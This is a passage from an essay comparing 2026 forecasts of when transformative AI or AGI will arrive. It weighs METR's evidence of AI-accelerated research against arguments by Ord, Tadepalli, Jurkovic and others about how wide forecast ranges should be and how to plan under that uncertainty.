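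In August, even the most aggressive version of the group's model put the chance of a speed-up this large by November below 4%. Either something very unlikely happened, the model was too confident, or the new estimate is too high. Lifland and colleagues looked for faults in the model but reached no firm conclusion. They also report that METR would not be surprised if Anthropic's overall rate of progress were between 1.3 and 3 times its historical rate.

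Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that the estimate of AI's contribution is probably too high. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as a major cause of the acceleration, but had not ruled out faster growth in the compute used for experiments. If experiment compute grew at twice its trend, that alone would speed up progress by a factor of 1.24, and other causes would have to supply a factor of about 1.6 to explain a twofold acceleration. This matters for the forecast because a company can't keep increasing its compute faster than the trend for long.

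Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls that AI made their own work up to 12 times faster. Tadepalli calculates that with even a sevenfold speed-up, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than give up its best AI. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of the team's staff, or 30% of its computing power, to use the newest models instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up of about 1.3 times.

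That comparison probably understates the speed-up, because GPT-5.2 was already useful for research and OpenAI's researchers were valuing only the improvement since then. Tadepalli accepts that the true speed-up is higher than 1.3. The sevenfold figure still looks much too high for research as a whole, even if people do save that much time on some tasks.

### What forecasters currently expect

Recent forecasts differ by decades, partly because they are about different milestones.

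| Forecast | Milestone | Middle of forecast | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, April–May 2026 (FRI) | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 | Middle half: 2039 to 2065 |
| Ord, earlier in 2026 (Forethought) | AI that could take over the world if misaligned and is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress | 2038 | 80% interval: 3 to 100 years |
| Kokotajlo, earlier in 2026 (Forethought) | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 | 80% interval: 2027 to after 2050 |
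| AI Futures Project, November 2026 (Lifland and colleagues) | Same level of ability as in Kokotajlo's forecast | None given | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 |

A single date conveys little of Kokotajlo's earlier forecast. His most likely single year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and he gave a 10% chance of a wait of roughly 25 years or more. Ord points out that most people who hear "four years" imagine something like three to five. The later update, which replaces this forecast, assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down, so the two aren't fully comparable.

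The LEAP dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, so they are earlier than they would be without that assumption. The median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving by then. Allowing for the other 20% makes the probability of AGI about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The overall median then falls in the late 2050s, and the 90% date falls after 2100. These figures are approximate, since the median answers to two questions need not come from the same people. FRI reports that superforecasters also gave AGI an 80% chance this century, with a slightly earlier median of 2047.

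Definitions explain some of the gap between these forecasts. AI could transform the world before it meets LEAP's demanding definition of AGI, and before most panellists agree that it has. LEAP's experts seem to think so too. On average, they gave a 35% chance that AI's impact by 2040 would be at least comparable to agriculture's, which is higher than the chance they gave AGI by about the same date.

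Definitions are unlikely to explain the whole gap. The time horizon would double 41 times between 2026 and 2050 even if each doubling took seven months. Experts who expect AGI in 2050 must therefore think that the trend will slow greatly, or that success on software tasks is a poor predictor of success in most other jobs. They also answered before METR published its findings about Anthropic.

Forecasters who followed those findings closely have mostly moved to earlier dates. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) suggests a median of perhaps early 2028 for superintelligence if nobody intervenes to slow it. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Patel's earlier median was 2032 for an easier milestone, AI that learns on the job as well as a person.

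Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thinks some people are overreacting to METR's report and others should have changed their forecasts months earlier.

### How much should disagreement widen a forecast?

Ord argues for a broad distribution mainly because well-informed people disagree. In early 2025, Dario Amodei wrote that AI comparable to a country of geniuses would almost certainly arrive by 2030. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, has given a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Anyone who adopts a narrow range around either date must believe that the other side is very unlikely to be right. Ord thinks few people have good grounds for that much confidence, especially when the experts come from different fields and know different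 things.

Ord writes that forecasters' distributions are usually broad. In a set of leading estimates that Epoch AI summarised in 2023, every 80% interval was at least 50 years wide. He suggests that averaging the distributions of a few experts who disagree would be a reasonable starting point.

The last row of the stall table could equally describe the average of two forecasters' predictions, where one is certain that the trend will continue and the other is certain that it will stall. The late end of the interval is 4 times as far away as the early end in the first forecast, about 6 times in the second, and about 14 times in their average. Much of the width of such an average comes from uncertainty about which forecaster is right.

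Averaging experts' forecasts is less convincing when the experts have different milestones in mind. If one gives a date for automating research and another gives a date for automating all office work, averaging the dates treats a difference in definitions as uncertainty about the world. The experts should also be reacting to the same evidence. A 2023 forecast that its author hasn't updated is a poor guide to what they would say today.

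Those who favour a narrower range mostly argue that the evidence has improved. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) says that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, a simple extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Jurkovic considers METR's report substantial evidence for a timeline of less than two years, even after allowing for doubts about the report and about models of what happens next.

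The evidence can bring the median forward a long way without making the distribution narrow. Ord gave about a 20% chance of transformative AI within five years. Suppose someone with the same view thinks METR's findings were four times as likely if transformative AI is less than five years away as if it isn't. The odds rise from 1:4 to 1:1, and the probability from 20% to 50%. But the findings are equally likely whether the wait is 20 years or 100, so the other 50% is spread over later dates in the same proportions as before. The chance of waiting more than a century falls only from 10% to about 6%.

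Evidence should move the late end of the forecast much earlier only if it rules out the reasons for a long wait. METR studied AI research, and Tadepalli points out that people who expect a long wait often accept that this research may soon be automated. They doubt that an automated AI researcher could quickly learn every other kind of work, because the data may be hard to collect. Faster research at Anthropic doesn't settle whether it could, or show that investors will keep paying for data centres.

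Past errors are also a better reason to move forecasts earlier than to narrow their ranges. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, AI experts and the public had all underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. When they predicted something within six months, it worked fairly well to assume six to 18 months instead. This is a good reason to doubt forecasts that assume a slowdown. But 18 months is a short test, and AI companies mostly had enough money and chips during that time, so the comparison doesn't show what happens when those run out.

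Forecasts have also moved too much for a narrow distribution to be credible. According to Ord, the average forecast on the site Metaculus of the time left until AGI fell from about 50 years to about 5 within five years. If a forecaster's median often moves further than they had thought likely, their distribution was too narrow. Large revisions alone don't prove that a forecast was unreasonable, since strong new evidence should change it.

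For a milestone that current trends put about four years away, an 80% interval of 2 to 8 years seems to be about the narrowest the record supports without strong evidence of acceleration. Even a modest probability of a stall moves the upper end well past a decade. A narrower range needs a specific argument that acceleration will continue until the milestone, and METR's report provides only part of one.

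### Planning with a wide distribution

A broad distribution doesn't require people to divide their effort in proportion to the probabilities. Suppose one project helps only if transformative AI arrives within five years, and another helps only if it arrives later. If the chance of early arrival is 20%, the first project has the higher expected value if it would do more than four times as much good given early arrival as the second would given late arrival. If the chance is 50%, the first only has to do more good than the second.

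Work aimed at early dates could plausibly be that much more valuable. If AI arrived early, the world would have had less time to prepare, and fewer people work on AI safety and governance now than probably will later. People can therefore accept Ord's full distribution and still spend most of their time preparing for AI that arrives in the next few years.

Ord agrees that governments, universities and civil society should do more to prepare for early arrival. He worries that people who specialise in making AI go well may have focused too much on early arrival and neglected slower projects. The charity network Giving What We Can, which he helped found in 2009, took 17 years to grow to more than 10,000 members. He also nearly didn't write his book *The Precipice*, because he thought AGI might be too close.

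A book takes about five years to have much effect. By Ord's estimates, it has a one in five chance of coming too late, so it loses only a fifth of its expected value. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it is still the best about half the time after they account for AI timelines.

Jurkovic instead recommends work that can produce results within six to 12 months, such as persuading AI companies or the state of California to slow development. This follows naturally from a median forecast of early 2028. If the chance of arrival within five years were 80% instead of 20%, Ord's book would lose four fifths of its value, and few slow projects would still be worth starting.

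Mowshowitz rejects plans that assume superintelligence can't arrive in 2027, as well as plans that fail if it doesn't arrive that year. The example with an accelerating trend and a possible stall gives a 16% chance of arrival within two years and a 27% chance of a wait of more than ten years.
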